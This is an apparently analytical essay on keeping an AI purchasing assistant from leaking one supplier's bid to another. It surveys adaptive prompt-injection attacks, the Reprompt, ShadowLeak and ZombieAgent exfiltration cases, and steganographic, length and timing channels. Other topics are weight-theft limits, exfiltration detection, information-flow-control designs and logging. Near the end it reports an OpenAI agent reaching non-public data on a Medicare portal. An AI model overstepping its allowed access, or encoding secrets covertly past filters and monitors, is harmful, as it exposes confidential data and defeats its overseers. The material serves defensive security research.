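A short test without an alarm is weak evidence that the provider deletes prompts. If 1% of prompts leak and one in ten readers of a leaked canary uses it, each canary has a 0.1% chance of revealing the leak. Fifty canaries would have only a 5% chance of revealing it, 1,000 a 63% chance, and 3,000 a 95% chance. Leaks also come in clusters, as when an attacker controls a server for two days, so the tester should spread the canaries over several months.

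Attestation could provide stronger evidence of erasure, but the attested code would have to destroy its storage keys at the end of each task, much as Apple's servers replace theirs at each restart. The customer would also have to encrypt each prompt so that only the attested machine could read it, because Moore's attackers seem to have copied prompts before they reached a model. These measures would not erase an email that the assistant had already sent, or a memory that the product is supposed to bring back in the next session. For the memory, the manufacturer would still need the test with invented suppliers.

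## How much gets past a controlled output

Even a perfect reset can't take back what the assistant has already sent, so Supplier A's price stays secret only if the output controls worked while the assistant was running. Developers usually test those controls with a collection of known attacks, but another supplier who wanted A's price would study the controls first and look for something they don't check.

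### Filters against an attacker who adapts

A filter's score on a fixed collection of attacks overstates its protection. The collection contains already published attacks, and developers often train the filter on those attacks or similar ones. The score is also an average, but an attacker needs only one wording that works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. In the automated attacks, a program proposed text, scored how close it came to working and used the score to improve the next attempt. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants. For most of the 12 defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For example, on the AgentDojo benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded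 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

Four of the defences were filters. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. PIGuard's better result may be worth little in practice because Liu found that it also blocks many harmless tasks. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office procedure, such as a new company policy that required an extra step. A filter strict enough to catch them would probably block many real policies too.

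Defenders reply that several layers of protection make an attack more expensive. Nasr and colleagues still got past combined filters, though they accept that filters are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attackers. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether an attack was possible, regardless of cost. Their results therefore don't show whether an attack would cost supplier B more than the pump contract is worth.

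Defenders also point out that real attackers get fewer tries. The automated attack on the filters received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. B would see neither, and a dozen strange emails might make the buyer suspicious. But if the filter can be downloaded or bought, B could test emails on its own copy and send only the version that worked.

Keeping the defence secret provides limited protection. MELON, another of the 12, runs each task a second time without the user's request. If the model makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as caused by planted text. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this method and 95% with full knowledge of it.

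The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Testers found only one serious weakness in Anthropic's newer classifiers, so a developer can make a filter much harder to beat, at least for a narrow range of dangerous subjects. In January, The Hacker News listed an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that got past BrowseSafe, a defence designed to protect AI browsers from planted instructions.

All 12 defences in the 2025 tests depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, so the results aren't evidence against a harness that accepts only "A", "B" or "C".

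### Reprompt and the second request

Some controls fail because they cover too few cases. A web link could open Microsoft Copilot Personal, the consumer version of the assistant, with a prompt already entered. The single-click attack in Varonis' *Reprompt* used such a link.

Copilot's safeguard against sending out private data applied only to the initial request. The planted prompt told Copilot to carry out each action twice, and the safeguard did not check the second attempt. Copilot then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server, which could base each new request on Copilot's previous answer. Anyone who inspected the original link would have seen only the opening instruction, not the later requests for data.

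Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The attack did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The safeguard broke the security engineering rule of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every request, including repeats and requests that start inside the system. If the purchasing assistant's filter checked only the first message in an email thread, the assistant could reveal A's price in the second.

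### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

*ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security firm Radware, describes a flaw in ChatGPT that affected users who had connected it to Gmail and let it browse the web. A planted email could make ChatGPT add private data to the end of a web address and then open that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own network would probably have missed it. According to SecurityBrief US, Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI told Radware in September that it had fixed the problem.

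OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses. The researcher, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, said ChatGPT would now open an address only exactly as provided, even if told to add something to it.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the same researcher then got around this rule. The attacker supplied a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter, each digit and a space. ChatGPT could open them without altering any, and the order in which it opened them spelled out the data. With 37 addresses, each visit carries up to log₂ 37, or about 5.2, bits. A six-digit price would take six visits.

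OpenAI's rule restricted what an address could contain but not the information conveyed by the choice of address. Any choice between permitted actions can carry information, even if each action is harmless by itself. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI then restricted which links from emails the agent could open. The check against an index of public addresses, which OpenAI described later in January 2026, leaves a similar gap. A limit on the number of links the agent may open during a task would cap the total information that could leak, as a query budget does for repeated answers.

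### Wording, length and timing

A content check examines the message the assistant sends, but it cannot compare that message with the one the assistant would have sent if the secret had been different. Suppose the assistant sends B a polite email with 20 places where either of two wordings would do, such as "soon" or "shortly". Those choices allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions of the email, enough to encode any whole-dollar price up to $1 million. A filter searching the email for A's price would find no number.

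Steganography is the hiding of information in innocent-looking material. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, methods based on language models can hide almost as many bits as the text's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. Their attacker has taken over the server and can choose each token directly. B would have a harder job, because its planted text would have to give the model a code and get it to apply the code accurately.

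The length of a message can also carry information. If a harness allows any length from 1 to 500 words, the length alone can carry almost 9 bits. Length can also reveal information without an attacker's involvement. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) cites research that used a model's response time to infer how many tokens it had produced, and from that, which language it was translating into. It also cites research that exploited speed-up methods that generate predictable text faster than unusual text. Prompt caches also reveal information through timing.

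The harness can close the length and timing channels if users don't need an immediate reply. For example, the purchasing assistant could send its one-letter recommendation at 5 p.m. in a message of fixed size, however long the comparison took. If the comparison failed, it would still have to send a message of the same size. Timing is harder to hide in a chatbot that displays its answer as the model writes it.

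### What encrypted traffic reveals

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but usually not its size, because an encrypted message is longer than the original by a fixed amount. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider can therefore see the size and timing of each piece.

In 2024 researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed that packet sizes could reveal what an assistant was writing. If a service sent one token at a time, an observer could subtract the constant overhead from each packet's size to get the token's length. The researchers gave the sequence of lengths to language models, which guessed the sentences. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* quotes their claim that, in ideal conditions, they could reconstruct 29% of responses and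 infer the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, found that the accuracy varied greatly between prompts and models, and noted that an attacker can't check whether a guess is right. It fixed the problem by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of the response, so that the piece's size no longer showed the token's length.

McDonald and Bar Or, two Microsoft researchers, then showed that an observer could recognise a conversation's topic even if the service grouped its tokens. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version to 28 models up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. For 17 of the models, they estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic, an observer could identify 5%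 to 20% of those conversations without a false alarm.

The "without a false alarm" result is uncertain. Even if a classifier wrongly flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 4,000. In traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic, that rate would produce two or three false alarms for every conversation on that topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their results cautiously, but they also found that the attack improved with more training data, and a government or internet provider could collect far more than they did.

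They tested three defences and scored how well the classifier separated the target topic from other traffic, with 100% meaning perfect separation. The table shows their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was especially vulnerable and the defences helped it less than they helped other models.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each piece | 97.5 | 92.9 |
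| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1 | 93.3 |

Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. However, Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the classifiers still recognised the topic almost perfectly. Adding fake packets doesn't delay the answer, but it typically doubles or triples the traffic. Making every packet the same size and sending packets at a constant rate would give stronger protection, but it would also increase traffic and slow down answers.

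OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or collected their main results before these fixes. After testing the random padding on a Microsoft service, they judged that the remaining leak was probably not a practical risk with current techniques. For the purchasing assistant, the leak would matter mostly if an observer wanted to know whether the company was comparing pump bids, because identifying the topic would not reveal A's price.

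### Limits on volume and stolen weights

A volume limit works best when the secret is very large, like the weights of a leading AI model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. If a data centre lets out at most 100 GB a day, an attacker needs at least ten days to extract a 1 TB model. At 1 GB a day, the theft takes at least 1,000 days, by which time the model may be obsolete. The limit holds whatever method the attacker uses, as long as it covers every way out of the data centre.

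Ryan Greenblatt proposed this in February 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put preliminary limits of this kind, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, on the systems that hold its weights. They are meant to slow a theft enough for the company to detect and block it, even if the attacker has otherwise broken deep into its systems. Anthropic did not publish the limits and expected to need time to lower them enough.

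The output limit can't be lower than customer traffic, because customers' answers leave through the same channel. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post from early 2026, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB in size. A limit high enough for all that text would delay a theft by only one day. A commenter thought both figures could be up to ten times larger for a single data centre, which would leave the delay in the same range.

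An attacker who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers, and the company would soon notice their requests failing. To stay hidden, the attacker has to use only spare capacity. If the limit is 100 GB a day and customers use 80 GB, 20 GB is left, and stealing 1 TB takes 50 days. The company can't reduce this margin to zero because it needs some spare capacity for busy periods.

The company can also set a lower limit if it compresses its customers' text inside the data centre, because text compresses much better than weights do. Compressing with a language model extends the one-day delay to about five days for ordinary chat, or ten if the company adapts the model to the subject.

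*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, goes further by keeping the strong model's written answer inside. A weaker model outside drafts its own answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, so the strong model sends out exactly ten bits. The post reports that this closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. If the method worked every time, it could extend the delay to about 250 days. But it often fails, and yes-or-no questions may not give a customer a fact that the weaker model doesn't know.

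Attackers can use compression too. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that the usual compression methods keep a model quick to run, which a thief doesn't need while copying it. The thief can compress the weights much more heavily, then decompress them later and repair the damage with further training. Halving the size this way would halve the time needed to copy the weights out.

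None of this protects the pump bids. A limit of 1 GB a day lets out 8 billion bits, and A's price takes only about 20 bits to encode.

### Checking outputs for hidden data

An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose to detect this by repeating some of the server's work on a trusted machine. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the seed, the trusted machine can calculate which token the server should have picked and compare it with the one the server sent.

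The two machines sometimes disagree even if neither is compromised, because the order in which a processor adds numbers slightly changes the result. The checker therefore has to accept any token that such small differences could explain. In these experiments, the next token was uncertain at about 2% of positions. If the checker would accept any of nₜ tokens at position t, the attacker can hide at most log₂ nₜ bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Over the whole answer, the attacker can hide at most Σ log₂ nₜ bits.

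For one 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the check cuts the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At 1,000 GB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. This assumes that the attacker has no side channel such as timing, can't alter the logs and can't predict which answers the company will check.

A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), deals with false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many answers. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one token that didn't match. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set their method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it raised a false alarm in nearly every series of 250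 honest answers.

The new method builds up evidence gradually. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. If the server is honest, the factor averages at most 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 200 is at most one in 200. The method averages seven such scores, each for a different degree of mismatch. Allowing for errors in q, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitoring continues, if the traffic and software stay similar to those used to estimate q.

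Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on four models. If the attacker didn't know the seed, the method always detected the leak, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only where two tokens were almost tied, which made the leak slower but harder to detect. The method detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model, typically after 85 answers, but did not detect one of 0.030 bits per token from another within 250 answers.

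At that undetected rate, it would take more than 260 trillion tokens to steal a 1 TB model, but about 660 tokens, or roughly a page of text, to steal A's price.

The check also wouldn't detect an instruction planted by supplier B. Repeating the calculation reveals tampering with the server's choice of tokens. But if B's email causes the model itself to encode A's price, the trusted machine will process the same email and produce the same words.

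### Leakage in bits

These studies measure success in different ways, including the share of attacks that work, a classifier's score and the number of days a theft takes. The manufacturer can't work out from any of these how much of A's bid could reach B. A better test would measure, in bits, how much leaks when an attacker who knows the defence tries to increase the leak.

The tester would put a random price in A's bid for each run and let the attacker write B's emails, see the results and try again. The attacker would then guess the price from everything B can observe: the text, length and timing of messages, and the assistant's actions. If p₀ is the chance of guessing correctly without the assistant and p₁ the chance after observing it, the leak is

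log₂(p₁ / p₀) bits.

Suppose there are a million equally likely prices, and an attacker who has adapted to a filter guesses correctly in 2% of fresh runs. The leak is log₂(0.02 / 0.000001), or about 14 bits. The filter prevents an exact guess 98% of the time, but one observation still makes a correct guess 20,000 times more likely. An assistant that can give the attacker only one of three answers, with fixed length and timing, can't leak more than 1.6 bits in a run.

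The figure for three answers is a maximum that follows from counting, while the filter's 14 bits would be a minimum, because a better attacker might extract more. The tester should therefore report how many attempts the attacker made, how much computing power they used and whether the leak was still growing when the test ended. The tester should also report how many of the buyer's ordinary tasks the assistant completed under the same settings, since a filter can leak very little by blocking every message.

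## Whether strict designs can still do open-ended work

A strict design can also stop leaks by blocking nearly everything. FIDES, for example, completed about half of AgentDojo's banking tasks, while an ordinary agent completed nearly all. Critics conclude that such a guarantee makes an assistant useless. The objection is most serious for open-ended work, where the assistant must read something before it can choose its next step.

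### How restrictions accumulate

In a system such as FIDES, the label on the assistant's context can only become stricter as the assistant reads, a problem security engineers call *label creep*. The purchasing assistant starts the morning with a trusted context that anyone may read. After it opens supplier A's bid, only the buyer and A may read what it writes. After it opens an email from supplier B, only the buyer may. When the buyer asks it to remind all three suppliers about Friday's site visit, the harness blocks the reminder, even though it contains no secrets, because the assistant wrote it in a context that had held both documents. The harness would also block an order, because untrusted text might have influenced it.

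A reset helps because once the harness has discarded the context and the data in it, it can safely discard the context's label too. This works between unrelated jobs, but a reset in the middle of a job would make the assistant lose what it had just read.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents, without running a language model. They generated thousands of artificial tasks and counted the share of tool calls that introduced or inherited a high-sensitivity label. When agents had to pass messages through one another, each intermediary also picked up the label, and this avoidable spread grew as tasks got longer. Direct connections reduced it, but even the best layout left many calls with a high-sensitivity label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification.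 Their count probably overstates the harm, since a policy may still allow a call with a high-sensitivity label.

### Reading in a disposable copy

APPA confines risky reading to a temporary copy of the context, called a fork. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe how it works:

1. The harness copies the assistant's context, including its label. A copy without the label would offer an easy way to escape the restrictions.
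2. The assistant fixes the form of the answer before the copy reads anything. The form may include yes-or-no answers, numbers within set limits and choices from a list, but no free text.
3. The copy reads the document, and only the copy's label becomes stricter.
4. The harness checks that the answer fits the form, passes it to the original context and discards the copy.

Suppose the buyer wants the assistant to check that every bid is complete and then send the reminder about the site visit. A separate copy of the assistant opens each bid and returns "yes" or "no". The original context has never contained a bid, so the assistant can send the reminder, provided the company's rules don't treat a bid's completeness as confidential.

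In the dual LLM pattern, the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. A copy in APPA and a subagent in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) can both use tools, because the software still checks the labels at each call. The copy can therefore follow up on what it finds. When APPA blocks a call, it lists the permitted ways to proceed, such as completing a missing earlier step, getting a one-off approval or creating a fork.

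Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows they wrote themselves. In one, the assistant must check an employee's personnel record and then send a routine update to the whole company. With three recent models, APPA completed 88% to 90% of the work, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With open policies, the same system completed slightly more, 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 35.5% of runs. In another test with one model, removing forks cut completion from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the plans for recovering from a refusal cut it to 35%.

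These workflows suited APPA because its designers wrote them to exercise its features. On AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, APPA again stopped every attack. It completed 64% to 77% of the work, compared with 82.5% to 95.8% for a control with permissive rules. Part of the gap comes from automatic scoring that rejected correct answers because they lacked an exact phrase.

Two versions of FIDES did much worse on Bench-Corp, completing 36% to 46% of the work and letting attacks succeed in 26% to 35% of runs. But Kravchenko and colleagues gave FIDES policies that left out some rules the workflows needed, such as exactly who may receive a document. The comparison is stronger evidence that a strict design fails when its rules are incomplete than that APPA is better than FIDES.

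### Labels that last from one request to the next

An untrusted document can also affect a request the user makes days later. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of a user who has an assistant save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the money goes to the attacker even though the assistant does what the user asked.

SPA calls its planning model once per request. The model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and ordinary code works out the label at every step before any tool runs. If a step would break a rule, SPA abandons the request instead of letting the model revise the plan, because repeated attempts might get an unsafe plan past the check.

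After a successful request, SPA stores each result with its label. The next planning call receives a description of the result, such as "price extracted from B's bid", but not the price itself. If the new plan uses the price, the price keeps its original label. This would prevent B's planted warranty preference from entering a later plan as if it were the buyer's own.

SPA also labels decisions, which closes a gap in FIDES's guarantee. If a plan sends B a request for a better offer only when A's price is lower, every step that depends on the comparison inherits A's label, so the check would reject that request.

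Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with the small model GPT-5.4-nano. They also split each task into two to five successive requests, with stored results carried from one to the next. The table compares SPA with and without its label checks. Both versions fix the plan before reading any tool results.

| | Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
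| One request, no label checks | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| One request, label checks | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| Several requests, no label checks | 62.5 | 0.3 |
| Several requests, label checks | 35.3 | 0.2 |

In the single-request tests, the label checks stopped the only four successful attacks in 949 runs, but completed tasks fell by almost half. The attacks were too weak to show whether the labels' protection justifies that loss. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, without any defence, followed none of AgentDojo's planted instructions in 160 runs. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack hardly tests instructions that lie dormant in memory.

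Most of the rejected plans used outside information in an action that required trusted input. Most purchasing actions are of this kind, since every order contains a price from a supplier's bid. If the ordering tool accepts only trusted input, SPA will reject every order. Girrens and Wang suggest *endorsement*, in which an explicit check raises a value's trust level for a limited purpose. For example, the buyer might compare the price with the original bid and endorse that number but not the rest of the document.

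### A check outside the conversation

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, consider an outsider who misleads the assistant about what it is doing without planting any instructions. In one attack, the outsider asks the assistant to complete its part of a shared document. In another, the assistant removes false entries from a list, and the remaining entries reveal the secret. In a third, the request comes through one channel and the assistant discloses the secret through another.

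They first tried these attacks on an assistant whose instructions required it to get the owner's consent before answering a request for information. With this defence, the assistant had leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected details under earlier attacks, but it leaked 43.8% to 75.6% under the new ones. It often didn't ask for consent because it didn't recognise that it was disclosing anything.

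Their own system, FlowSeal, makes the check unavoidable. The company registers its protected records and who may receive them. Code intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. It allows output to trusted recipients and blocks output to those on a prohibited list. For anyone else, it calls a separate model, which sees the protected records and the proposed output but none of the conversation, and returns "safe" or "blocked". If B persuaded the assistant to fill in A's price on a shared page, the separate model would still compare the entry with A's bid.

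FlowSeal cut leakage under the three attacks to between 0.5% and 2.3%, and the assistant still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The highest completion rate for an instruction-based defence was 75.9%. With another research group's output filter, the assistant completed only 25.1% of harmless tasks and leaked 62.2% of the details under the shared-document attack. These results are evidence against the idea that strictness always reduces usefulness, although Shim and colleagues ran the output filter without the input filter that normally accompanies it.

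FlowSeal was much worse than the other defences tested at sharing information it should have shared. When the data's owner was willing to consent, it disclosed only 32.7% of the requested details, while the others disclosed 61.0% to 85.6%. The assistant also asked for consent less often with FlowSeal.

FlowSeal's usefulness also depends on the separate model's judgement. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that always blocked unknown recipients, the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. A rule that always allowed them raised leakage to 24.9%. Shim and colleagues also did not test prompt injection. Someone who could control the proposed output might try to include a hidden instruction to the separate model.

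### Who decides what may be released

All three designs still depend on judgement. In APPA, whoever writes the rules decides which returned values the assistant may trust and who may read them. B's bid could make the copy answer "yes" when pages are missing, and the harness would accept the answer because it has the right form. In SPA, the company has to decide how much trust each tool requires. In FlowSeal, the company has to register the right records, and a model decides whether a message reveals them.

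Declassification requires an explicit decision to release information. Suppose the buyer wants to ask B to deliver before March 3, the date in A's bid. APPA can submit the exact message and recipient to a fixed rule, a person or another model for approval. The approval covers only that message and doesn't relax any labels, so the assistant would need another approval to give the same date to supplier C.

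Researchers disagree about how much to rely on a model when deciding whether to allow an action or a release. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each part of the input influenced the output, then has a language model allow or deny the action. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model may identify relevant passages, but the release must also meet fixed conditions, and the model's explanation does not count as authorisation.

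More precise labels would leave fewer decisions to make. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a tool call and removes the labels of the others. It eliminated 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on one agent, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. That miss rate may be acceptable for routine email, but the method lacks the certainty that made labels attractive for confidential bids.

### Approval fatigue

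Many agents leave these decisions to their users, who get tired of making them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompts didn't make clear what the user was approving. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to asking the user, which is to have a model review actions, and that users may have little control over this model.

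Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

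The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the third group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the first. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Prompt fatigue doesn't easily explain this, because the third group had fewer prompts than the first. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why the third group blocked less.

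People may also approve a harmful action because the approval prompt leaves out information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain this information. "Can you deliver before March 3?" looks harmless unless the prompt tells the buyer that the date came from supplier A's bid. A system that tracks labels could show where the date came from, so labels would be useful even if a person made every decision.

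Companies can avoid some approval prompts by limiting what an action could damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox wouldn't help with a message to B, because the message has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

### Single-purpose assistants

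Many companies may not need an open-ended assistant. A purchasing department compares bids, answers suppliers' questions and chases late deliveries in much the same way each time. It could use a separate assistant for each of these tasks, with fixed permissions and a reset after every job. Labels would then have little time to accumulate, and the company would write a few rules for known tasks instead of anticipating every request.

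The simulation by Gregory and colleagues gives this approach some support. Assigning sensitive tools to dedicated agents reduced restricted calls in every layout. Using more agents also helped, but it gave the company more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190.

However, the buyer has to carry information between these assistants herself. If she copies A's delivery date into a message to B, she declassifies it by hand, probably without being asked to consider whether A had agreed to that. Employees who find the approved assistants too narrow may also paste bids into a general chatbot, where none of the company's controls apply.

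For a sealed tender, single-purpose assistants are probably the better choice, because the procedure is known in advance and the bids should stay separate anyway. They are a poor substitute for a general office assistant, which people use for unplanned requests. The argument extends to other businesses only as far as their work is predictable, which neither the simulation nor Bench-Corp measures.

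### A fair comparison

The published results can't settle the dispute because each test leaves out something important. Bench-Corp has long workflows, but its attacks are fixed and it doesn't compare APPA with filters. SPA's tests carry memory between requests but barely cover delayed attacks. FlowSeal was tested against outsiders who could adapt during a conversation but didn't plant instructions. In all three cases, the designers tested their own system.

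A fair comparison would run the same model through several weeks of purchasing work with filters, under each strict design, and as a set of single-purpose assistants. A run without any protection would show how much of the work the model could do. The company would write its labels and rules first, and the buyers would then make some requests it hadn't anticipated. Memory would last from one session to the next, so an email in the first week could affect an order in the last. The attackers would know how each defence worked and have the same amount of time and computing power to adapt to each one.

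Real buyers would have to handle the approvals, because a simulated approver who never gets tired or misled would make the strict designs look better than they are. The testers would record the number of tasks each system finished, the bits of A's bid that reached B, the harmful actions the buyers approved, and the hours the staff spent on rules and approvals. The objection would fail if a strict design finished almost as much work as the filters and leaked far less, without taking much more staff time, but not if it finished that much only because the buyers approved nearly everything.

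## Whether to keep or erase the record

Both the testers in such a comparison and anyone investigating a real leak would need a record of everything the assistant read and did. If supplier B bids one dollar less than A, the manufacturer has to find out whether the assistant disclosed A's price, which message contained it and whether C received it too. A reset destroys much of that evidence. But a log detailed enough for this investigation also contains A's price, and it may be kept for years after the tender ends. An intruder who can't get past the assistant's output controls could steal the log instead.

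### What a useful log contains

A chat transcript is rarely enough. In the ServiceNow leak, a transcript might have contained only an administrator's routine request and a routine reply. An investigator would also need to know that an ordinary user had written the ticket and that the agents had acted with the administrator's permissions. For a leak of A's price to B, a useful log might contain these entries:

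| What the harness records | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the task | The buyer asked for a reply to B at 10:14 | Whether anyone requested the action |
| Where each piece of context came from | B's email, from outside; A's bid, from the tender folder | Who could have planted text, and which secrets were within reach |
| Each tool call and its result | A message to B, which the mail server accepted | What left, when and to whom |
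| Each policy decision | Allowed, because B is on the supplier list | Which rule failed |
| Versions of the model, instructions and policies | The settings in force that morning | How to repeat the run |

The harness should write these entries, because a model's account of its own actions may be wrong or controlled by planted text. The mail server and the network proxy should keep their own logs in case an attacker takes over the harness.

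The storage should be append-only, meaning that software can add entries but not change or delete them. One way to expose tampering is to give each entry a hash that also depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the log server could recalculate the whole chain or delete the latest entries, so the server should regularly send the latest hash to a machine that somebody else controls. The assistant also shouldn't be able to read the log. Otherwise, the job that answers B's email could find A's price there, as it could in a shared notes folder.

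### Attacks spread over many sessions

A stateless service can't notice an attack spread over many sessions. As with the query budget, something outside it has to keep count.

Counting flags across sessions can make a weak detector useful. Suppose a filter flags 20% of an attacker's sessions and 1% of an honest user's. If the company counts flags over 30 sessions and investigates every account with at least four, it will catch about 88% of attackers and only about one in 4,500 honest users. To do this, it has to store only an account name and some numbers for each user.

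These figures assume that the flags are independent, but a buyer whose honest work involves odd documents may collect a flag every day. An attacker can also divide the 30 sessions among ten accounts, so that each has only three sessions and can't reach four flags. Counting flags for each secret at risk instead of for each account, as a query budget should, makes that harder. If the company learns in August how to recognise an attack from June, a counter won't help find it. The company can search the June sessions only if it still has some record of them.

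### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was in that position in 2026. In June, one of its internal agents, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Accounts differ on the date, probably because it was early on June 19 in Canberra and still June 18 in the United States.

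OpenAI documented the case by August 12, after searching the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, 83 days after the event, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the incident on September 23.

The review began after the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI linked to its own agents on July 20. If OpenAI had deleted all its records after 30 days, the evidence of the Medicare visit would have disappeared just before that date.

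Because OpenAI had the records, it could tell the agency fairly precisely what its agent had done. The agent had run commands on the server through the public reporting page, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

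Outsiders could not check OpenAI's account. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on September 25 that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. His news outlet examined archived copies of the site and found that the site's own code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to bypass any barrier to reach the data. OpenAI's email describes more than following a link, but it is a summary by the company whose agent was responsible. An independent investigator could probably settle the dispute by reading the logs.

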